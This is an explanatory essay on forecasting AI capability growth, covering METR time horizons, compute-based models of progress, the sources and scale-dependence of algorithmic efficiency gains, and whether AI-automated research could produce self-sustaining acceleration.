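The exception was WeirdML V2, in which a model has five attempts to submit working code and cannot use outside tools. A single straight line fitted its results best, although only about a year of its data predates reasoning models. On the other three measures, several accelerating curves fitted nearly as well as the pair of lines, so the data do not establish how fast progress is now speeding up.

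*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) also separates reasoning from the underlying models, but it fits an S-shaped curve to each. It estimates that growth from the underlying models began to slow in November 2024 and that growth from reasoning would soon slow too. However, choosing an S-curve assumes that growth will eventually level off. METR objects that the first half of an S-curve looks like an exponential, so tiny differences in the data can greatly change the predicted ceiling. METR's November results do not yet look like a plateau.

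### Straight on which scale?

METR's time horizon curves steeply upwards when plotted in hours, while the ECI rises in one straight line or in two with different slopes. Most of this difference comes from the vertical axis. Nguyen and Fithian estimated each system's ability directly from the tasks it solved, much as the ECI does with benchmarks. After rescaling, those abilities matched the logarithm of METR's horizons with an R² (the share of variation that a fit accounts for) of 0.996. A gain of a fixed number of points on an ability index therefore corresponds to multiplying the time horizon by a roughly fixed factor.

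How fast progress appears depends on the scale used to measure ability. The step from 5 to 12 hours between two versions of Claude Opus would exceed all the progress before it if every extra hour represented the same gain in ability, but would be no bigger than an earlier step from 5 to 12 minutes if every doubling did.

A simple model shows why doublings may be the more natural unit. Suppose a long task is a chain of steps and an AI system has the same chance of failing at each. It has even odds of completing 34 steps if that chance is 2 per cent, and 69 steps if it is 1 per cent. Halving the error rate doubles the horizon, so exponential growth in the horizon may reflect only a steady percentage fall in errors.

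Doublings of the time horizon are not all equally hard. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks taking people from 2 to 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI systems. Moving from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. Nobody knows whether difficulty also rises unevenly among tasks that take days or weeks.

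The tests themselves can therefore cause a bend in the trend. Two measures bent in the same year, but this is only moderate evidence that the bend is real, because benchmark designers target tasks that current models can almost do, which could distort both measures in the same way.

By Sahal's identity, as long as compute grows by a steady percentage each year, a trend that forms a straight line when plotted against the date also forms one against the logarithm of compute.

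### From compute to time horizons

Whitfill and colleagues argue that compute is the cause. Their model has two equations:

Y = F(A·C)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β)·E^λ

The time horizon, Y, is a function F of effective compute, A·C. The second equation is the research-effort model, with experiment compute, E, as the only research input.

Suppose that 1 per cent more effective compute lengthens the horizon by γ (gamma) per cent. Effective compute is a product, so its growth rate is the sum of the growth rates of its two parts:

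growth of Y = γ × (growth of C + growth of A)

In the research-effort model, the growth of A settles at λ/β times the growth of E. Whitfill and colleagues calculate that this takes only months when compute is growing as fast as it has been. Substituting it gives:

growth of Y = γ × [growth of C + (λ/β) × growth of E]

They then assume that developers divide their research and development compute between training and experiments in constant proportions. C and E must then grow at the same rate, g, and the equation becomes:

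growth of Y = γ × (1 + λ/β) × g

Whitfill and colleagues infer from history that γ stays constant as AI improves. The time horizon and compute both grew at constant rates from 2019 to 2025, which under this equation could happen only if γ was constant. If it stays constant, time horizon growth is proportional to compute growth, so halving compute growth would also halve time horizon growth.

They put γ at about 0.45 and use an earlier estimate of 0.95 for λ/β. If compute quadruples every year, these values imply that the horizon doubles about every seven months, which matches the record. If compute only doubled every year, the horizon would double about every 14 months.

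The compute record involves some guesswork. Whitfill and colleagues reconstructed OpenAI's spending from its tax filings and Epoch AI's data, then estimated how much compute the money bought, based on assumptions about which chips the company used and how heavily it used them. They found that OpenAI's compute and its models' horizons grew at almost the same rate.

### A test with time held still

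Developers often release several models of different sizes trained by the same methods. In July 2024, Meta released three versions of Llama 3.1, with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). They score about 115, 125 and 128 on the ECI, according to the data accompanying Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*. Differences in release date cannot explain these gaps, because all three models came out on the same day.

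Whitfill and colleagues tested their equation on the Llama 3.1 and Alibaba Qwen 2.5 model families. If γ is constant, the logarithm of the time horizon should rise linearly with the logarithm of training compute, with the same slope for both families. They had 30 data points and estimated most of the horizons from benchmark scores. They measured Llama's horizons on METR's own tasks, but less carefully than METR normally would.

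A single slope accounted for most of the variation within families, with an R² of 0.906, but the line flattened for the largest models. One likely reason is that Meta trained all three Llama models on the same text, which was too little to make full use of the biggest. Whitfill and colleagues therefore replaced each model's actual compute with the smallest amount that could have trained an equally good model, which raised the R² to 0.949.

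This is good evidence that increasing training compute over a roughly 10,000-fold range improves ability when methods and dates stay fixed. It is weaker evidence that γ is constant, because a curve that bends slightly downwards fits better, at 0.972, and Whitfill and colleagues do not regard two families as decisive.

The test also leaves out half of the theory, because comparing models that share the same methods cannot show why methods improve. Methods have improved a lot. Google's Gemma 3 model with 27 billion parameters came out eight months after Llama 3.1 and scored about 131, slightly above a Llama model 15 times its size, though the uncertainty ranges overlap. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that methods became about 3.5 times as efficient each year, with a 95 per cent range from about 2-fold to 37-fold. At the central estimate, better methods would account for nearly half of the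 growth in time horizons if training compute quadrupled annually.

### What the history cannot decide

The claim that experiment compute drives this other half comes from the second equation, not from the data. An analyst could replace that equation with one in which methods simply become 3.5 times as efficient every year, whatever developers spend. The new model would fit 2019 to 2025 equally well. The two versions differ only in what they predict if compute growth changes. Here are the resulting doubling times for the time horizon, with γ at 0.45:

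| What drives progress | Compute grows fourfold a year | Compute doubles each year | Compute stops growing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time alone | 7 months | 7 months | 7 months |
| Training compute, with methods that improve over time | 7 months | 9 months | 15 months |
| Training and experiment compute, as in Whitfill and colleagues | 7 months | 14 months | Keeps getting longer |

The Llama and Qwen test is evidence against the top row because it shows that training compute matters. It does not distinguish between the other two rows.

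Leaving out human researchers also makes compute look more important. When Whitfill and colleagues included them, they gave labour about two-thirds of the weight in research and assumed that staff numbers would keep growing by 60 per cent a year, as OpenAI's had. Halving compute growth then cut the growth of time horizons by about 45 per cent instead of 50. The difference is small because training compute still has its full direct effect, and because compute had been growing much faster than staff. If compute stopped growing altogether while hiring continued, then on the same figures the horizon would eventually take about five years to double.

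This variant still assumes that researchers improve methods faster only if there are more of them or they have more compute. It leaves out ideas from universities, rival companies and other fields. A company that slowed its own compute growth could still benefit from these ideas, much as chipmakers learned from their rivals' production.

### A forecast for the 2030s

Whitfill and colleagues then used their equation to project the effect of slower compute growth. They took OpenAI's forecasts of its spending to 2030, reported by the news site The Information in 2025. Under these forecasts, compute stays close to its old trend until about 2028 and then grows more slowly. In their projection, AI reaches a one-month time horizon at 50 per cent reliability in 2033, compared with 2029 on the old trend. At 80 per cent reliability, the delay is seven years.

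The delay is longer at 80 per cent reliability because AI systems always reach a given horizon at 50 per cent first, so more of the progress towards the 50 per cent milestone happens before the slowdown. For the same reason, a slowdown delays difficult milestones more than easy ones. If γ declines as compute grows, as the slight downward bend might suggest, the delays would be even longer, and a one-week horizon at 50 per cent reliability would arrive seven years late instead of two.

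Whitfill and colleagues describe the forecast as mainly illustrative. The forecast itself includes a time trend, because it assumes that the amount of computation a dollar buys will keep growing at its 2018–2025 rate. It also excludes the possibility that AI systems take over research and improve AI without additional compute.

Recent progress has overtaken the trend they used for comparison. A working month is about 167 hours, a little under four doublings from Opus 4.6's estimated 12 hours in February 2026. At 129 days each, four doublings would take until around the middle of 2027. This makes their specific dates look late, but it does not refute their equation, which concerns what happens when compute growth falls.

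### The case for a straight line

The participant in the January 2026 discussion who had Claude plot chip progress against investment questioned forecasts like this one. In the participant's view, time horizons would leave their trend if people stopped investing in AI, or if AI began to speed up research massively. Otherwise, a straight line plotted against dates should predict better than a model that tries to account for changes in compute, because the things that make progress harder as a technology advances and the things that make it easier tend to cancel out.

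There is a good practical argument for forecasting AI capability from calendar time. A forecast based on compute requires a forecast of compute, and companies often change their spending plans. Every extra parameter also adds error, as Nagy and colleagues found with a formula that combined time and production.

The Llama and Qwen results, however, count against treating the straight line as a causal explanation. If more training compute makes a model better at a given date, slower growth in training compute should make next year's models worse than they would otherwise have been. For the line to stay straight, something else would have to compensate, such as developers working harder on efficiency when compute is scarce. That may well happen to some extent, but there is no reason to expect it to offset the loss exactly.

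Straight-line forecasts also have a mixed recent record. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which introduced the method behind the ECI, reports that a forecast made in September 2024 would have been slightly too low. In January 2026, Cotra extended the trend in METR's time horizons to the end of the year and got a little under 20 hours. Cotra raised this to 24 hours in case progress had sped up, but within weeks considered even that much too conservative.

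Both sides agree that a drastic cut in investment would slow AI progress. They disagree about the effect of a moderate change, such as compute doubling each year instead of quadrupling, and no such change has happened yet.

### Eighty years of computing as capital

In *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, Douglas and Verstyuk (2025) looked at a longer period and measured computing as an accumulated stock. Each year they added American investment in computers, converted from dollars into calculations per second, and subtracted an allowance for machines that wore out or became obsolete. They assumed that AI research used a constant share of the total. Unlike cumulative production in Wright's law, which never falls, this stock would shrink if people stopped buying computers.

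They combined the stock, K, with the number of people in relevant computing jobs, L:

output = A·K^0.2·L^0.8

A is overall productivity. The 0.2 comes from American industry statistics, not from AI's history. Research organisations spend about 80 per cent of the value they add on pay, and in standard economic theory that share equals labour's weight in production, which leaves 0.2 for computing. With these weights, doubling the computing stock raises output by 15 per cent, while doubling the workforce raises it by 74 per cent.

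This explains why AI papers and patents doubled only about every ten years while computing resources doubled about every two. Over ten years, five doublings multiply the stock of computing by 32, and 32 to the power of 0.2 is 2. The formula fit patents (R² of 0.93) and papers (0.88) better than it fit measures of what AI systems could do (0.66 to 0.79).

Those performance measures grew much faster than the formula predicts, with an index of many benchmarks doubling every two and a half to three years. Douglas and Verstyuk suggest that AI's share of computing was rising, contrary to their assumption. Sales at Nvidia, which makes most AI chips, rose from an amount equal to 3 per cent of American spending on computer equipment in 2010 to 18 per cent in 2022.

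The study is weaker evidence for cumulative investment than it looks, because almost all the growth in the stock came from computing getting cheaper. The amount of money invested rose much less. Since the price of computing fell at a fairly steady rate, the stock was close to a time trend, and a formula with the date in place of K would probably have fitted about as well.

The paper also notes that the "AI winters", periods between 1974 and 2000 when funding dried up, do not stand out as exceptions. This is weak evidence that AI progresses regardless of funding, because the data before 2000 have only one point per decade, too few to reveal a slowdown lasting a few years. Papers and patents are also poor measures of ability, because researchers can publish more without AI getting much better.

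### Did compute cause the acceleration?

If progress is proportional to compute growth, then the faster progress since 2024 should have come with faster compute growth. Compute that had been growing fourfold a year would have to grow sevenfold a year for time horizons to grow 40 per cent faster, and nearly tenfold for their doubling time to fall from seven months to 129 days.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that training compute for leading models has grown about four- to sixfold a year since 2010. This long-run average could hide a brief surge, but it gives no sign of one large enough.

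A better explanation is that developers changed how they used compute. Reasoning models depend heavily on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. They also use more compute when answering a question, which C in Whitfill and colleagues' model leaves out. Developers had previously used little compute for reinforcement learning, so they could increase that amount much faster than their total compute. This would also explain where progress sped up, because reinforcement learning works best when a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming. AI systems have remained weaker at tasks that need judgement.

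A surge of this kind is limited because once reinforcement learning takes up a large share of compute, it can grow only as fast as total compute. *METR Time Horizons* therefore predicts a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. On this account, compute still sets the long-run pace, but a discovery about how to use it can raise progress above that pace for a few years. A model based on elapsed time would not have predicted the surge either.

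Progress at Anthropic had not slowed by late 2026. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR, which had access to internal company data, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (EconoTimes, 2026) gives the increase as 1.9-fold on Anthropic's version of the ECI. Compute growth would have had to rise from fourfold to sixteenfold a year to double the pace on its own.

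Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) report in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that METR guessed about 80 per cent of the speed-up came from AI systems helping with research. Outsiders cannot check this guess properly. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that people at both organisations were unsure how to interpret it.

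If the guess is roughly right, it undermines the assumption that experiment compute is the only research input that matters. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that extra research labour, in this case from AI, has already roughly doubled the pace of progress without hitting a compute shortage. Davidson thinks this rules out the strongest versions of the view that compute is the bottleneck, but that a shortage could still slow progress later. Part of the speed-up may instead have come from reinforcement learning making progress easier for human and AI researchers alike.

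Forecasters who had modelled AI's contribution to research did not expect the change either. Lifland and colleagues had published forecasts less than three months earlier, and even the most aggressive gave less than a 4 per cent chance that progress would be at least 1.7 times its historical pace by November 2026.

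## Would algorithms keep improving if computing power stopped growing?

By the usual estimate, the compute needed to train a model of a given ability falls to about a third of its previous level each year. That estimate comes from years when compute was growing fast, and later experiments suggest that much of the progress depended on that growth. If so, freezing computing power would slow algorithmic progress, which would continue at full speed only if it depended on time alone.

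### Where the threefold figure comes from

A simple way to measure algorithmic progress is to choose a milestone and track how much compute developers need to reach it. For example, the compute needed to match AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier, fell 44-fold by 2019. But Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress* warns that the result depends on the milestone. Better methods look unimportant if the milestone is easy, because older methods could have reached it with a little more compute. Older methods might have needed almost unlimited compute to reach a hard milestone, so better methods seem to explain nearly all of the progress.

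Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, avoided choosing a single milestone by fitting a formula to 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. They began with a scaling law:

L = L0 + a/N^p + b/D^q

L is the loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next word. N is the number of parameters, D is the amount of training text, L0 is the loss that no model could avoid, and the other letters are constants. Ho and colleagues then multiplied N and D by factors that grow exponentially with the calendar year, so a newer model is treated as if it were larger and trained on more text. The best fit implied that the compute needed to reach a given loss halves every 8.4 months, with a 95 per cent range of 4.5 to 14.3 months. This is roughly the familiar threefold gain in efficiency each year.

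The formula therefore assumes a time trend, because only the date can improve the methods in it. Ho and colleagues also tried versions in which p and q changed over time, so that newer methods gain more from scale. These fitted almost as well, so the data could not rule out that possibility. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* also raises it but leaves the test to future work because there were too few suitable models.

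The formula also treats all developers as equally skilled on any given date. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, explains that this can bias the estimate in either direction. If the developers with the best methods also use the most data, the formula attributes some of the methods' effect to data and understates algorithmic progress. If developers with good methods use less data because they need less, the formula overstates it. In controlled experiments, loss falls much faster with extra data than Ho and colleagues' fit implies. From this gap, Whitfill tentatively guesses that the estimated rate is about nine times too high, in which case the computing requirement would halve every six years instead of every eight months. The gap could have other causes.

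If the central estimate held from 2014 to 2023, efficiency would have grown 22,000-fold. Ho and colleagues call this extrapolation naive. They saw no gain even half that size in their data and warn that some inventions may help only large models.

### Searching for a 22,000-fold gain

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find the inventions behind that number. They started with ablations. They took a small modern model, with 3.6 million parameters, replaced one part at a time with an older equivalent, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss. A newer way of representing word order made training 44 per cent more efficient, and moving the step that rescales the model's internal signals made it 87 per cent more efficient. No single change they tested in this way doubled efficiency.

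The changes also produced a 7.9-fold improvement together over the main design of the early 2010s, less than the 21.7-fold improvement expected from multiplying their individual gains. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that parts work best with others of their own generation, so an old part does more harm in a new model than in an old one. Even after they added published estimates for inventions they had not tested, such as better training text, the total improvement at small scale stayed below 100-fold.

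### Two changes that gain with scale

The older design, the LSTM (long short-term memory network), processes text one word at a time and stores information about earlier words in a memory of fixed size. In 2017, Google researchers introduced its replacement, the Transformer, which compares each word directly with the earlier words in a passage instead of relying on a summary of them.

Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and Transformers at a range of sizes, up to 29 million parameters. After subtracting the unavoidable loss, they found that the rest fell in proportion to C^(−0.067) for LSTMs and C^(−0.093) for Transformers, where C is training compute. If a Transformer gets ten times more compute, an LSTM therefore needs about 24 times more to keep up, so the Transformer's advantage more than doubles with each tenfold increase. The advantage grew from 7.9-fold to 29-fold within the range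 of the fitted curves they compared, and they extrapolate it to about 77-fold at 2017 compute budgets. Four later refinements to the Transformer hardly changed the exponent and together improved efficiency by only a third.

The other change was in how to divide training compute between model size and text. Training compute is roughly 6·N·D, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens, so with fixed compute, a larger model must train on less text. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI advised using most of any increase in compute to enlarge the model. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that model size and text should grow in equal proportion, a rule named after their model, Chinchilla. With ten times the compute, Kaplan's rule makes the model about 5.4 times as large and uses 1.9 times as much text, while the Chinchilla rule multiplies both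 by about 3.2.

Gundlach and colleagues calculated how much more compute a developer needs when following Kaplan's rule, if Chinchilla's is correct. By their formula, the developer uses about 1.2 times as much compute as necessary for a training run of 10^20 FLOP, 3.7 times as much for 1.3×10^22 and 7 times as much for 10^23. Some developers may not have saved this compute by switching to Chinchilla's rule, since it is unclear which rule many of them had been following.

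Here are the gains over an LSTM at what the study treats as the 2023 level of compute. The shares are calculated using logarithms because the gains multiply.

| Source | Gain in efficiency | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer | 352-fold | 72% |
| Kaplan's rule to Chinchilla's | 3.7-fold | 16% |
| Changes whose benefit does not depend on scale | 2.6-fold | 12% |
| All together | About 3,360-fold | 100% |

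The two scale-dependent changes account for 88 per cent of the gain. In an earlier version of their paper, Gundlach and colleagues explained a 6,930-fold gain and attributed close to 90 per cent of it to these changes. Their revised total is 6.5 times smaller than the 22,000-fold estimate, and better data or untested inventions might explain the difference.

What Gundlach and colleagues call the "compute frontier" is the trend for notable models in general, which grows 4.1-fold a year and reached 1.3×10^22 FLOP in 2023. Ho and colleagues put the budgets of the leading models at about 10^25 FLOP, nearly 800 times higher. If gains keep rising with compute up to that scale, the largest developers gained much more than 3,360-fold. Someone training with 10^16 FLOP may have gained only about 20-fold in a decade, less than the 32-fold hardware improvement that Moore's law would have brought.

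These totals depend on a long extrapolation. As Epoch AI points out, the experiments stop at about 10^18 FLOP, while the estimates for 2023 are for budgets more than 10,000 times larger. If the gap between the two exponents is a quarter smaller or larger, the total could be anywhere from 485-fold to 35,860-fold, depending partly on where the curves are anchored. The two scale-dependent changes still account for most of the total. A more serious worry is that researchers have spent years learning to scale Transformers and very little time on LSTMs, so a better-tuned LSTM might narrow the gap.

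If the pattern is right, a single invention can look like years of steady progress. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* gives an example in which developers adopt Transformers in 2018 and then invent nothing, but the Transformer's advantage is ten times larger at 2025 budgets than at 2018 ones. The usual method would show a further tenfold gain in algorithms, or about 39 per cent a year, even though the algorithms had not changed. This apparent progress would end as soon as compute stopped growing.

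### Compute held at 10^18 FLOP

Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* uses figures from the study by Gundlach and colleagues to compare gains in algorithmic efficiency from 2017 to 2025 with and without growth in compute. With compute growing as it did, efficiency rose 21,400-fold, doubling about every 7 months. With compute held at 10^18 FLOP, a little below the trend for notable models in 2017, it would have risen 155-fold, doubling about every 13 months. Progress would have been about half as fast at constant compute, leaving methods nearly 140 times less efficient by 2025.

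Even a 13-month doubling time is too optimistic for a freeze in computing power, because most of the 155-fold gain comes from the one-time switch to Transformers. The rest comes mainly from the refinements that improved efficiency by a third and from mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each word. Gundlach and colleagues credit these models with a twofold gain. Together, the refinements and mixture-of-experts models improved efficiency about 2.7-fold in eight years, a doubling every five or six years. This calculation excludes better data and other improvements the study did not cover.

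The advantage of mixture-of-experts models may also depend on scale. Forethought cites two studies in which it grows with compute, reaching 7-fold at 10^22 FLOP in one and 20-fold at 10^20 FLOP in the other. If either is right, a larger share of past progress depended on scale than Gundlach and colleagues estimated.

The past may still be a poor guide to what would happen if compute stopped growing at today's much higher level. Forethought suggests that each new scale makes different methods worthwhile, and researchers have had little time to explore those that suit the largest current models. While budgets were growing, researchers also had good reason to look for methods that improve with scale. With fixed budgets, they would look harder for ways to save compute that don't depend on scaling up, and might find more of them than before.

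### Matching yesterday's models for less

Data on recent models suggest much faster progress. Scher (2025), in *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year*, studied catch-up progress, the fall in the compute needed to match an ability that some model already has. For each of a series of scores on an index of ten benchmarks, Scher tracked the least training compute any model had used to reach it. Between 2023 and 2025, this requirement fell 16-fold a year at the median score and nearly 60-fold a year in a weighted average. Scher's overall estimate was 20-fold a year, with an 80 per cent range of 2-fold to 200-fold.

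Two models from the Chinese company Alibaba illustrate the trend. Qwen2.5-72B took about 8.6×10^24 FLOP to train. About seven months later, Qwen3-30B-A3B outperformed it with about an eleventh of the training compute.

The method is noisy. Its estimates of the yearly fall ranged from 2-fold at one score to 30,000-fold at another. A critic objected that developers increasingly train their models to do well on benchmarks. Newer models also reason for longer before answering, which saves training compute by using more compute later. Scher accepted both limitations, but the critic agreed that threefold a year was too low for catch-up progress.

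Catch-up can be faster than progress at the frontier because followers can learn from the leaders' models. In distillation, a developer trains a model on the outputs of another, usually larger one. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97 per cent of the ability of an earlier model, BERT, with 3 per cent of the training compute. The 3 per cent excludes the compute used to train BERT. Distillation reduces the compute needed to reproduce an existing ability, but it does not by itself let a developer with the largest budget surpass the best existing model. After a freeze, followers could keep catching up for some time, but the leaders would need another source of improvement.

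Distillation may not explain all the fast estimates, because some studies tried to exclude distilled models and still found rapid progress. There is also evidence of real gains at modest scale. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that the training time needed to match the loss of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, fell 700-fold by 2026. GPT-2 was already a Transformer, so the switch from LSTMs cannot have contributed. Some of the gain may come from software that runs the same calculations faster, a speedup that the studies based on FLOP do not count.

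### Better data at the same scale

Better training text could account for many of the gains that ablations miss. Developers once trained on loosely filtered web pages, but now select, rewrite and generate text much more carefully. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) tested how much this matters by combining published training recipes and text collections from each year between 2019 and 2025. They trained small models on these combinations, using at most 10^19 FLOP each, and compared the models' scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks.

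Better text improved efficiency 12-fold over the period, and better recipes improved it 3.7-fold. Together they raised efficiency by a factor of 1.57 a year, doubling it about every 18 months. This is the most direct evidence on progress at constant training compute, though it all dates from after the switch to Transformers. It suggests that methods would have kept improving without larger training runs, at roughly two-fifths of the growth rate implied by the threefold figure.

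The experiments could underestimate progress in model design. Patel and Han argue that much research went into making large training runs possible, for instance by keeping them stable, and that small models gain little from this. The experiments could also overestimate how much better data would help large models, which have more capacity to absorb mediocre text. Forethought cites a study in which filtering the text helped at small compute budgets but hurt at large enough ones. Most of the collections also draw on the same stock of web pages, which developers cannot keep filtering indefinitely. Text written by AI systems or commissioned from experts could extend the gains, but Patel and Han did not test it.

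Holding compute constant in these tests also does not remove its influence on the inventions. People developed the recipes and text collections while the field's computing resources were growing. If that growth had stopped in 2019, some of the improvements might have come later or not at all.

### Does reinforcement learning need scale?

Most of these estimates cover only pretraining, when a model learns to predict text. But some of the largest recent gains came from reinforcement learning done after pretraining. According to Epoch AI, early reasoning models did as well on some science and mathematics benchmarks as ordinary models with roughly ten times the training compute.

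Reinforcement learning probably works only on models that already have some ability, because a model that never solves a problem earns no reward to learn from. Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, attributes reinforcement learning's recent success partly to language models that had become good enough to earn some reward from the start. Forethought adds that small models stop improving at a much lower level than large ones. Gundlach and colleagues measured how the benefit of Transformers changes with compute, but nobody has done the same for reinforcement learning. That would be difficult because reinforcement learning follows several other training stages, each of which affects the result.

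If models only need to reach a minimum level to benefit, a freeze today would not matter much, because the leading models have already passed it. Developers could keep improving them with better problems and ways of checking answers. A freeze would slow progress much more if the benefit keeps growing with model size. In February 2026, Epoch AI observed that AI had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, and considered better data a more likely explanation than scale-dependent methods. This is some evidence that progress can continue for a while without larger training runs.

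### Bigger training runs and more experiments

In the model of Whitfill and colleagues, compute improves methods only by letting developers run experiments. Gundlach and colleagues mostly report a different effect, in which larger training runs benefit more from methods that developers already have.

If training runs stopped growing, old methods would immediately stop yielding extra gains from scale, but researchers could keep finding new methods with the chips they had. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments used 90 per cent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, and final training runs used the other 10 per cent. If total compute also stopped growing, progress would depend on how well additional or better researchers could make up for the experiments that more compute would have allowed. An attempt to estimate this from companies' past choices was inconclusive.

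Researchers may also need large experiments to recognise a method whose advantage depends on scale. The Transformer's advantage was modest at the smallest budgets that Gundlach and colleagues studied, and another method might look worse than its rivals until someone tried it with far more compute. Conversely, an OpenAI researcher quoted by Epoch AI says that many ideas work well in small tests but fail in large ones. Growing budgets make the best methods easier to spot. At today's scale, even a badly built Transformer beats a carefully tuned LSTM by a wide margin. If budgets stopped growing, researchers could still improve methods for the scales they have, but they might never learn which methods would have worked best at larger ones.

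## What changes when AI does the research?

Neither the time trend nor the experience curve has a term for the people who do the research. The research-effort model does, but it takes the number of researchers as given. It assumes that companies hire them and that the technology they work on does not make them more numerous or more able. This is a safe assumption for most products, since a cheaper solar panel does not help anyone design the next one. Chips are a partial exception because engineers design them on computers, but people have still done most of the thinking.

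AI systems can write research code, run experiments and suggest what to try next. If they do this well enough, every improvement in AI adds to the labour available for improving it further. Progress could then speed up even if developers hired nobody and bought no more chips.

### The condition for self-sustaining acceleration

With both labour and experiment compute as inputs, the research-effort model reads:

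dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β)·(L^α·E^(1−α))^λ

A is the efficiency of AI methods, L is research labour, E is experiment compute, and α is the weight of labour. As before, β measures how fast ideas get harder to find, and λ allows for researchers duplicating one another's work. Forethought considers a future in which AI does all the research, so that L rises in proportion to A, while E stays constant. Replacing L with A and dividing both sides by A gives:

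(dA/dt)/A ∝ A^(λα − β)

Better methods raise the growth rate by supplying more labour (λα) and lower it by using up the easy improvements (β). Growth therefore accelerates if λα is larger than β. Forethought calls the ratio of the two the returns to software research:

r = λα/β

If r is exactly 1, methods improve by a constant percentage each year, just as in a time trend. Here is what other values would mean if λα were 0.5 and efficiency took six months to double the first time:

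| r | First doubling | Fifth doubling | Tenth doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 6 months | 4 years | 54 years |
| 1 | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months |
| 1.2 | 6 months | 4.8 months | 3.6 months |
| 3.6 | 6 months | 2.2 months | 19 days |

Cunningham and colleagues call accelerating growth "self-sustaining" and distinguish it from full automation. Even if AI did all the research, progress could still slow down if the difficulty of finding new ideas rose quickly enough.

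Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates r by comparing how fast AI software has improved with how fast the number of researchers has grown. If each doubling of researchers has brought more than one doubling of efficiency, r is probably above 1. Forethought estimates that efficiency doubles about every six months and concludes that software has probably improved faster than the workforce has grown. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) cites another study with central estimates of r from 1.2 to 1.9 for three areas of AI research.

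This method's weakness is that computing power was also growing. If methods would have improved only half as fast at constant compute, as the figures from Gundlach and colleagues suggest, an r of 1.2 would fall to 0.6. The values Whitfill and colleagues used for their variant with human researchers (0.95 for λ/β and about two-thirds for α) also give an r of roughly 0.6. But AI researchers would become more able as well as more numerous, which raises r.

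### How much acceleration does Forethought expect?

After adjusting for compute shortages and for AI becoming smarter, Forethought settled on a median r of 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. It spread the probability evenly across that range on a logarithmic scale, which gives about a 60 per cent chance that progress would keep accelerating, at least at first, once AI had taken over the research. The 60 per cent therefore reflects Forethought's judgement that acceleration is somewhat more likely than not.

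Even if r is below 1, progress would still jump when automation arrived. Forethought imagines AI that replaces each human researcher with 30 equally capable systems, each thinking 30 times as fast. It expects software progress to then become 2 to 32 times faster, with a median of 8. The value of r determines whether progress speeds up further after that or slows down again.

In Forethought's simulations, there is about a 60 per cent chance that at least three years of AI progress would happen in one year, and about a 20 per cent chance that at least ten years would. A year of progress here means a year at the recent pace, and about half of that progress came from compute. The simulations hold compute constant, so software would have to make six years of its usual progress to produce three years of overall progress. Forethought also assumes that software can improve only so far, and guesses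 that it could become between a million and ten thousand trillion times as efficient.

Cunningham and colleagues asked in September 2026 whether today's AI, which does only part of the research, already meets the condition. In their calibration, raising efficiency by roughly 15 per cent gains one point on the Epoch Capabilities Index. That point must raise research productivity by at least 15 per cent for the process to sustain itself. They estimated from engineers' reports of how much AI helps them that each point had raised research productivity by about 9 per cent since coding agents appeared. This gain was too small, although it had been rising.

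They also describe how an acceleration could begin and then stall. Suppose that two necessary processes each use half of the compute in training, and AI is good at improving only one of them. Cutting that process's compute use by a factor of a hundred would reduce the total by just under half, and further improvements to it would save almost nothing more. In a METR note (2026), two of the paper's co-authors add possible shortages of data and of several kinds of compute. They did not find the evidence for any of these overwhelming, and could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

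### Can extra researchers do without extra chips?

Researchers have to test their ideas, and tests use chips. If a developer had a million AI researchers working around the clock but didn't add chips, it might soon have far more ideas than it could test.

How much this matters depends on how well labour can substitute for compute. Forethought's formula is fairly generous on this point. If labour and compute have equal weight, a hundred times as much labour gives ten times as much research. But suppose that each is of little use without the other, as in this formula:

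research = 2/(1/L + 1/E)

If L and E both start at 1, a hundredfold increase in labour raises research to 1.98, and no amount of labour can raise it above 2.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to find out which kind of formula is right, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. In their basic model, labour and compute were substitutes. In a second model, which allowed for the growing size of the leading AI systems, they were complements, meaning that each needs the other. The choice between the two models depends on whether useful experiments have to grow along with the largest training runs. If they do, the limited data suggest that software improvements alone could not sustain an acceleration, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*

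Forethought replies that better algorithms also reduce the compute needed for experiments and training runs, so the same chips can handle more of them. This is true, but an experiment that uses less compute is useful only if its result still holds at full scale. Developers with plenty of labour could also turn to research that needs fewer chips.

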